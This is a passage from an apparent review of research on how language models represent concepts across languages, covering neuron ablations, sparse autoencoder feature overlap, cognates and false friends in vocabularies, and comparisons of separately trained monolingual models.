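$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[\cos\left(h_k + \alpha_{i,k} v_i,\, C\right) - \cos\left(h_k,\, C\right)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the state for sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward step. In layers 1 to 20, the target was the average of the states for English sentences and their translations, which represented the shared region. In layers 21 to 32, the target was the average of the states for the other language alone. The researchers kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores in each group, about 0.2% of all neurons.

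They then switched off the neurons that move states towards the shared region and asked the models factual questions. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B on questions that it had originally answered fairly well. They measure how far its answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 1:

| | Italian | Dutch | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Change with the 1,000 neurons off | −0.49 | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
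| Change with 1,000 random neurons off | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the model needs these neurons to bring a question into the shared region, where it can find an answer, but the pattern across languages doesn't fit this well. Italian and Dutch states were close to the English ones at every depth, so they should need the least moving, yet switching the neurons off hurt performance most in these two languages. The neurons for Italian and Dutch were also largely the same, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 (about 857 of the 1,000 neurons were in both sets), and their activity had almost no correlation with whether a sentence was in Italian. These neurons may do general work that any question requires. Asking English questions with the same neurons switched off would help separate the two explanations.

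The neurons that move states back towards a particular language were mostly in the last layer and more specific to that language. Their overlap was 0.51 between Dutch and Italian, 0.37 between Japanese and Korean, and 0.23 between Japanese and Dutch. Tezuka and Inoue describe this as specificity to language families, but Dutch is Germanic and Italian is Romance. The alphabet Dutch and Italian share, or their closeness to English in the model, could explain their overlap equally well.

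The method also assumes that English is at the centre of the shared region, because the target point is an average of English and one other language. It can't test whether the region would exist without English, as it did in the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained.

### Sharing that depends on training

Other evidence suggests that shared concepts are less universal than these studies imply. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, did not use features that correspond to single directions. At each layer they grouped the hidden states of many English and Mandarin tokens into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. For a sentence and its translation, they calculated what share $p_c$ of each sentence belonged to each cluster $c$, and added up the part the two had in common:

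$$\text{shared mass} = \sum_c \min\left(p_{\text{en},c},\, p_{\text{zh},c}\right)$$

They repeated this with the Mandarin sentences shuffled, so that the pairs no longer matched. The results for 5,000 pairs, averaged over all layers, were:

| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference | Layer with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 2 |
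| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 10 |

Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on training and is not a general property of language models. GPT-2 is weak evidence for this because it learned almost entirely from English text and could hardly have formed concepts for Mandarin. The difference between Llama and Qwen is stronger evidence, though the two families also have different tokenizers. Most of the shared mass in every model also appeared in the shuffled pairs, so the results would have greatly overstated the sharing without that control.

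The largest differences appeared in early layers, where Lindsey and colleagues found mostly language-specific features. This may be partly because the clustering assigned about 65% of tokens to a cluster in the early layers but about 40% later, so it may have missed shared concepts in later layers. The researchers also could not label much of the shared mass, which could include punctuation and sentence structure. Sharing increased with model size between the two Anthropic models but not among the Qwen models, though the studies measure overlap so differently that this is not a clear contradiction.

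Features that are active together in several languages may not do the same job in each. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on step-by-step solutions to the same problems in six languages. They trained one ordinary autoencoder and one with an additional objective that rewarded similar activations for the same problem in every language. Similar activations in the second autoencoder are weak evidence because it was trained to produce them, so the researchers also designed a test that swaps shared features between languages to see whether they are interchangeable. The swaps by Lindsey and colleagues worked, but they involved a few groups of features and one very simple question, so they don't settle whether features are interchangeable in longer reasoning.

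### Spelling or meaning

None of these studies separates features that respond to a shared spelling from features that respond to a shared meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) comes closest, using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a text from one alphabet to the other replaces every letter with its counterpart but keeps the words and their meaning the same.

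Karne gave Gemma 3 27B 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between pairs of texts, averaged over the model's 62 layers:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | an English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
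| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The overlap of 0.39 is good evidence for features that respond to meaning, since English and Russian sentences share hardly any tokens. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Script made little difference, whereas Verma and colleagues found that rewriting a text in Latin letters changed most of the units they examined. Two differences help explain these results. Serbian texts exist in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but models rarely see romanised Hindi or Japanese. Verma and colleagues also selected units that distinguish languages instead of counting all active features.

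Karne's comparison of Serbian and Russian has the same weakness as a comparison of Italian and Spanish. Serbian and Russian are related and have many similar words, so the overlap of 0.50 reflects both spelling and meaning. The gap between 0.50 and 0.39 doesn't measure the contribution of spelling alone, because the second figure also involves a change of wording.

The study also casts doubt on how researchers decide what a feature represents. They usually rely on short descriptions that another language model writes after reading the texts that activate the feature most. Features described in terms of content failed to respond to that content up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. A feature labelled "books" might therefore respond reliably to "book" but less reliably to "libro", and researchers couldn't tell this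 from the label. Researchers also often use such descriptions to group features in attribution graphs, so the problem extends to those groups.

Karne's design includes no false friends. Adding them would make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of feature, because the kinds should be active on different pairs of words:

| Italian and Spanish words | Features for spelling | Features for meaning |
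|---|---|---|
| burro (butter) / burro (donkey) | shared | different |
| farfalla / mariposa (butterfly) | different | shared |
| libro / libro (book) | shared | shared |

"Burro" means "butter" in Italian and "donkey" in Spanish, so a researcher could place the word in sentences in both languages and look for the layer at which a feature for BUTTER is active only in the Italian ones.

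## Training experiments: vocabulary, language mix and time

Researchers cannot remove the shared spelling of Italian "libro" and Spanish "libro" (book) from a trained model without changing other things. They can, however, train small models from scratch and vary which words share an embedding, which languages the text contains, or how long training lasts. Because these models are much smaller than commercial ones, the results show what can happen during training but not how large an effect is in the models people use.

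### Four vocabularies for Dutch and English

Škrjanec and colleagues trained four versions of their Dutch–English model on the same text with different vocabularies. They listed 2,806 cognates and loanwords, such as "winter", and 511 false friends, such as "brand" (fire in Dutch), all spelled identically in the two languages. They left out words that belong on both lists, like "monster", which in Dutch can mean a monster or a sample. The versions differed in which listed words had one embedding for both languages and which had a separate one for each. Names and punctuation marks each had a single shared embedding in every version.

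One experiment imitated a Dutch speaker who learned English late by training models on three times as much Dutch as English. Each pass through the text consisted of 300 million tokens of Dutch followed by 100 million of English.

They tested the models with surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. Psychologists use surprisal to estimate reading effort, because people tend to read unpredictable words more slowly. The test sentences came from two reading experiments with Dutch speakers. One experiment has 22 English openings, such as "The residents dislike the", followed by a cognate ("winter") or an English-only word ("prison"). The other has 32 Dutch openings, such as "De beelden van de" (the images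 of the), followed by a false friend ("brand") or a Dutch-only word ("kogel", bullet).

| Words with one embedding for both languages | Cognates compared with control words | False friends compared with control words |
|---|---|---|
| All identically spelled words | lower surprisal | lower surprisal |
| Cognates only | lower surprisal | no reliable difference |
| False friends only | no reliable difference | lower surprisal |
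| Only names and punctuation | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

A shared embedding made a word easier to predict whether or not its meanings matched across languages, and it never made a false friend harder to predict.

The probable reason is that the word occurs more often in training. The single embedding for "brand" is trained on both Dutch and English sentences, while the one for "kogel" is trained only on Dutch ones. To check this, Škrjanec and colleagues estimated how much of the advantage remained after accounting for how often each word occurs in the training text. For cognates, frequency in English, the language of the test sentences, explained most of the advantage, and Dutch frequency added nothing. For false friends, including English frequency halved the estimated advantage, which was then no longer statistically reliable (p = 0.06).

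They conclude that frequency drives the effect. This is plausible, but the calculation can't establish it, because the control words never occur in the other language. In this data, having a high frequency in the other language is therefore almost the same as being a false friend. The advantage may also still be there, since it only shrinks by half and narrowly misses significance.

Bilingual readers are faster on cognates but not on false friends, and only the model version in which cognates alone shared an embedding across languages showed this pattern. The usual multilingual design, which gives every identical string one embedding, did not show it. Škrjanec and colleagues don't regard the matching version as an explanation of human reading, since they had to specify for the model which words were cognates. The human evidence is also limited, because the reading experiment with false friends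 found no reliable difference from control words, so any model with no false-friend effect would match it.

Škrjanec and colleagues also averaged the hidden states of the words before each target word, using 500 sentences per language. The Dutch and English averages were dissimilar in all four versions, which suggests that the models distinguished the two languages. The vectors for "brand" nevertheless stayed similar when the word had one embedding, so distinguishing the languages was not enough to separate the word's two meanings. Surprisal can't show whether a model has separated them. The test sentences deliberately gave few clues to the next word's meaning, so a low surprisal mainly shows that the model gives the string a high probability.

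### Whether shared false friends do harm

If a model represents the two meanings of "brand" similarly, it might also understand whole sentences less well. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Friends Are Not Foes* with 24 models. They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, and trained one model on each pair with each of four vocabularies. Each model had 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

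The experiments separated the languages by renumbering tokens. If the original vocabulary has $N$ tokens, token $x$ in a Spanish sentence becomes token $x + N$, unless it is on the list of tokens to share. The tokenizer therefore splits the text the same way in every version, and only the set of shared tokens changes.

The token lists are based on vectors from the encoder XLM-RoBERTa. Each token that occurs in both English and Spanish has a similarity score, which is the cosine similarity between its average vector over 100 English occurrences and its average vector over 100 Spanish occurrences. The half with the highest scores includes words like "actor", which means the same in both languages, while the other half includes tokens like "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish.

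They then trained the models further, on English only, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested them in the other language. Guessing would score 33%. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test language | All common tokens shared | Only the more similar half | Only the less similar half | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75 | 74 | 75 | 43 |
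| German | 69 | 70 | 69 | 35 |
| Turkish | 49 | 56 | 52 | 38 |
| Chinese | 63 | 60 | 56 | 36 |
| Arabic | 61 | 61 | 49 | 33 |
| Swahili | 48 | 49 | 43 | 34 |

Without shared tokens, most models did little better than guessing, although all scored 75 to 79% in English. The pattern was the same for questions about a passage. Spanish answers exactly matched the correct ones in 36% of cases when the languages shared all common tokens, and in 0.6% when they shared none.

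Sharing the less similar tokens never did worse than sharing nothing. For Spanish and German, it worked as well as sharing the more similar ones. For Arabic, it was much less useful, even though the less similar tokens make up as much as 80% of the text in some pairs and the more similar ones only 10 to 20%. In Chinese and Arabic text, the tokens with matching meanings are often inserted English words.

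Kallini and colleagues ranked the tokens by similarity and cut the ranking in the middle, so the less similar half for English and Spanish may well contain many real cognates, not only false friends. The similarity scores also come from a model that itself has one embedding per token, which could give some false friends high scores. The tasks test whole sentences, so misreading one word would hardly affect the task scores. The results therefore show that a model can apply its English skills to Spanish despite shared false friends, but not that it understands the false friends.

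Kallini and colleagues compared the layer 6 hidden states of the 500 most similar and the 500 least similar tokens across each pair of languages. When a model shared all common tokens, the first group had much more similar hidden states than the second. When it shared none, the difference was smaller but remained, so some matching of meanings occurred without any common embedding.

One version shared embeddings only for the less similar tokens. In Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, these tokens ended up with more similar vectors than the tokens with matching meanings because they shared an embedding. In Spanish and German, the two groups were equally similar. Kallini and colleagues suggest that context can partly counteract a misleading embedding when the languages are closely related.

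### Concepts across the course of training

The models in both experiments learned from little text, so they may have stopped at a stage that larger models pass through. Körner and colleagues looked for such stages by repeating their experiment with averaged hidden states on 26 versions of EuroLLM 1.7B, saved at different points in its training on 4 trillion tokens.

In early versions of the model, the averages already worked at least as well as the word itself for most language pairs. If the model had first built a separate concept for each language and merged them later, the averages should have failed at the start. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early and then become more precise. The model got the most frequent words mostly right from early on.

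However, the first saved version had already trained on about 48 billion tokens, 120 times as much text as the Dutch–English models had available, so a phase with separate concepts could have ended before then. Results from two larger models don't settle this. Averaged states already worked in the first saved version of Apertus, but that version comes after 210 billion tokens. The first saved version of OLMo 2 comes after only 1 billion tokens, and its results with averaged states improved during training. However, OLMo 2 trained on an English collection that probably contains other languages only by accident, so its slow progress may come from the lack of text in other languages.

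EuroLLM learned to copy before it learned to translate. By the second saved version, it reliably repeated an English word when asked to, and in its early stages it tended to repeat the input even when the prompt asked for a translation. Copying often gives the right answer between French and English, because words such as "animal", "base" and "cage" are spelled the same in both. Those three words are among the five solved examples in one of the published French–English prompts, and another prompt includes "pollution", "structure" and "action". Such examples could teach the model to copy, which may partly explain why it also copied French "coin" instead of translating it as "corner".

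In the last tenth of training, the developers cut the share of English text from 50% to 32.5% and began pairing other languages directly with each other in the translated texts, instead of mostly with English. Translation improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, and with averaged states the model more often chose exactly the expected word. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the translated texts. But the share of high-quality sources such as books and Wikipedia also rose, from 9% to 34.4%, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

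### Neurons that come to serve several languages

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, propose a slower development in which a model first stores concepts separately for each language, then merges them because it has limited capacity. They examined saved versions of two BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and a small model they trained on 16 languages.

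They first trained probes to identify the language of a text from the hidden state of one randomly chosen token. In the smaller BLOOM model, the probes did well at every layer after 1,000 training steps. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and recovered towards the end. Martins and Dunn could recognise the language at every layer of a small Llama model, but they averaged over whole sentences, which contain many more clues than one token such as "libro".

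To find neurons for particular concepts, Riemenschneider and Frank took 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", with Wikipedia sentences that do or do not contain them. They machine-translated the sentences, ranked them by each neuron's highest activation and scored the neuron by average precision. For each sentence that contains the sense, this measure takes the share of sentences up to that point in the ranking that also contain it, then averages these shares. If two of four sentences mention an earthquake and a neuron ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the neuron scores 0.83. A neuron that ranks them first and second scores 1.

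For each concept and language, they kept the 500 best neurons. The overlap between languages grew during training, until any two languages shared about one in six. Chance would produce far less in a model with tens of thousands of neurons. The location of the neurons also changed:

| Stage | Where the concept neurons were | Where languages shared most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Before training and after 1,000 steps | concentrated in the first layer | little sharing |
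| From about 100,000 steps | early layers, then two peaks from layer 10 onwards | layers 10–17 of 24 |

An untrained model can only identify a concept by the words in the sentence, which explains why the concept neurons were concentrated in the first layer. The early layers still contained many concept neurons at the end of training, but the languages shared few of them. These early neurons probably respond to particular word forms, while the neurons in the middle layers respond more to meaning.

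Languages written in Latin letters used more similar neurons than languages in different scripts, so shared tokens seem to matter here too. However, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, four related Indian languages, also used similar neurons although each has its own script.

Riemenschneider and Frank then set the concept neurons to their typical values and had the smaller BLOOM model generate text without a prompt. With neurons chosen from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model generated Spanish text about volcanoes and tremors after 10,000 training steps, but after 400,000 steps it generated "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday". Across all 200 concepts, neurons chosen from Spanish text led mostly to Spanish output early in training and mostly to English output later. The later neurons apparently still influenced the topic but no longer determined the language.

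The switch to English doesn't show that the concepts themselves are English, because a model without a prompt has to begin in some language and English is the most common one in BLOOM's training text. Neurons chosen from Swahili sentences never produced Swahili text. At 10,000 steps, Spanish neurons also produced a good deal of apparent Portuguese, which Riemenschneider and Frank attribute to the similarity of the two languages. Some of it may be misidentified Spanish, since a program identified the language and the texts were short and often clumsy.

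There is good evidence that language models merge their representations of a concept across languages, but a lack of room is a less certain explanation for it. If a lack of room forces a model to share neurons across languages, larger models should share fewer of them. But the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model showed the same trends as the smaller one, and Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in the larger of two Anthropic models. Sharing may also be useful, since a model that represents EARTHQUAKE once can apply what it learned about earthquakes in English to Spanish.

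### How a second language changes English

If languages share concepts, learning French should slightly change how a model represents English. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, looked for such a change in 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers. Some learned only English, while others also learned one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

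Separately trained models are hard to compare, because training starts from random numbers and the directions inside each model are arbitrary. Suppose one model represents BOOK as (1, 0) and LEMON as (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosine between the two vectors for BOOK is 0, but the second arrangement is only the first one turned by 90 degrees. To remove such differences, researchers look for the rotation $W$ that brings the vectors $X$ of one model closest to the vectors $Y$ of the other:

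$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \|XW - Y\|$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated $W$ from 3,000 common English words and then compared 1,000 other concepts. They placed each concept on 50 scales between opposites. For "wedding dress" on the scale from white to red, they projected the concept's vector $x_w$ onto the direction $u$ from "white" to "red" in each model, and averaged the differences over all concepts:

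$$D = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{w \in C} \left| x_w^a \cdot u^a - x_w^b \cdot u^b \right|$$

The researchers subtracted the average difference between English-only models that started from different random numbers. The remaining difference was near zero for the embeddings (0.014) but larger for the deeper hidden states (0.386), peaking in the middle layers. They conclude that two models can represent common English words similarly but other English concepts differently.

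The rotation can't support that conclusion because it has no effect on $D$. Each model supplies its own direction from "white" to "red", so rotating a model rotates the concept and the scale together, and $(xW) \cdot (uW) = x \cdot u$. As expected, the published figure of 0.386 was the same whether the researchers calculated the rotation from embeddings or from deeper states.

The extra differences are also small compared with those between English-only models. The first two rows in the table compare models that saw the same amount of English, so the bilingual model trained for twice as long. In the last two rows, both models trained equally long, and the bilingual one saw half as much English:

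| Comparison | Difference between two English-only models | Median extra difference with a second language | Extra as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same English, same documents | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Same English, different documents | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Same total training, same documents | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Same total training, different documents | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The embeddings of English-only models differed from one another by 0.11 to 0.15, so the extra 0.014 is about 11%. The extra difference for the deeper states averages about 14%, so the two changed by similar relative amounts, and most of the contrast between them comes from the larger numbers in the deeper states. The middle-layer peak is better supported, since it remained when Mukherjee and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length. On another measure, which compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the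 embeddings changed more than the deeper states.

A second language seems to change English representations a little. The extra difference was above zero for all eight languages. The effect is general rather than specific to culture, since 100 words for physical things, such as body parts, changed at least as much as the mainly cultural concepts. The examples in which one language moves a concept towards red and another towards white are harder to interpret, because each bilingual model was trained only once and a different random start could have reversed some of them.

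If the influence came through shared spelling, French and Dutch should change English more than Persian or Chinese do. Mukherjee and colleagues plotted six of the languages by script and family and found no clear pattern. With one run per language, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect of spelling.

### Models that never saw the other language

Training each model on only one language is a stricter test of what arises without shared spelling. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* uses the Goldfish models for nine languages. These small models have separate vocabularies and 125 million parameters each, and were trained on comparable amounts of text. At most 0.1% of the non-English text was English.

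The study gave the models translations of the same sentences and compared the results by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose $X$ contains one model's vector for each sentence and $Y$ the other's, both with their averages subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\| \, \|Y^\top Y\|}$$

The score is 1 if the sentences have the same arrangement in both models, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. It is low if sentences that lie close together in one model lie far apart in the other. In the last layer, translations scored 0.78 on average. Shuffling the sentences of one language, so that the pairs no longer matched, lowered the score to 0.17. The gap was similar at every layer and grew with the amount of training text.

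Related languages scored higher, with 0.81 for English and French and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Difference in sentence structure predicted the score better than any other single factor. Individual words matched less closely. In one collection of sentences, words that translate each other scored 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The evidence is therefore stronger for whole sentences than for word pairs like "farfalla" and "mariposa" (butterfly).

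Five larger models from different research groups, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, gave similar results. Two of them, Minerva, trained on Italian, and Tucano, trained on Portuguese, scored 0.80 with each other, compared with 0.25 for shuffled sentences. Minerva scored 0.82 with an English model and Tucano 0.84, so the two Romance languages were no closer to each other than to English. If having many cognates made the arrangements more alike, one would expect Italian and Portuguese to be closer, though the quality of the individual models may matter more than the languages.

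The researchers also calculated a rotation between each pair of Goldfish models. For 89% of new sentences, the rotated vector was closer to the vector of its translation than to that of any other sentence in the test set. Without the rotation, this was true for 0.2%. More flexible mappings brought the vectors closer to their targets on average but identified the right translation less often, perhaps because they distort the angles between vectors.

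The next step was to use the rotation for activation patching. The English model processed a country's name in a sentence such as "The capital of France is". The researchers rotated its hidden states, copied them into a model of another language at the name of a different country, and checked whether the French capital became more probable. The results for 870 pairs of countries in each of five languages were:

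| What they copied into the model | Share of cases in which the new capital became more probable |
|---|---|
| The model's own states for the other country | 76–98% |
| The English model's states, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | about 50% |
| The English model's states, not rotated | clearly below 50% |

The rotation came from whole sentences of ordinary text, but it also worked for single country names, including those in Japanese and Chinese, which look nothing like the English ones. The paper describes the result as flipping the prediction, but it measured only whether the new answer became more probable, not whether the model would have given it.

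*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* also uses Goldfish models but reports that patching steers predictions in the expected direction without any rotation, most strongly in the early and middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, and harder to explain than the rotated result, since directions in separately trained models should not correspond. The rotated result is also better supported, because the comparison with unrotated states and random vectors shows what the rotation adds.

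### Common tokens as anchors

The results for separate models seem to contradict those of Kallini and colleagues. Separate models arrange their representations of sentences similarly even when they have no tokens in common, but a bilingual model whose two languages shared no tokens could hardly apply its English training to Arabic, German or Swahili.

The example of the two rotated models suggests an explanation. If two models arrange their vectors similarly, a researcher can calculate a rotation that maps one arrangement onto the other. Inside one model, nothing rotates the Spanish vectors onto the English ones, so a skill learned in English helps with Spanish only if both languages use the same directions. A token that occurs in both languages starts from the same vector in both, which ties the two arrangements together at that point. With enough shared tokens, the two languages would have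 to line up. On this account, languages have similar structures because people use them to describe the same world, and shared tokens help a model match those structures up.

None of these studies tests the explanation directly, but several results fit it. Tokens with matching meanings were enough even though they made up only 10 to 20% of the text. English words inserted into Chinese and Arabic text could have served as anchors despite the different scripts. When Kallini and colleagues separated the languages, they also separated names and punctuation, which removed the last possible anchors.

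Kallini and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which tokens shared between languages made only a marginal difference to encoder models. Harrasse and colleagues found multilingual features in the middle layers of their five-language models, even for Arabic and Chinese. However, those models used one vocabulary for all five languages, so words from one language inserted into text in another could have helped. Shared tokens may be a shortcut that small models need but larger or longer-trained models do not.

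Italian, Spanish and French would have many anchors, from "animal" to "libro" and their shared word endings. False friends such as "burro" (Italian for butter, Spanish for donkey) would cause problems, because the anchor would link words with different meanings. The models that Škrjanec and colleagues trained had not separated the meanings of such words by their last layer. Even EuroLLM, which was trained on far more text, copied the spelling of French "tour" (tower) into English.
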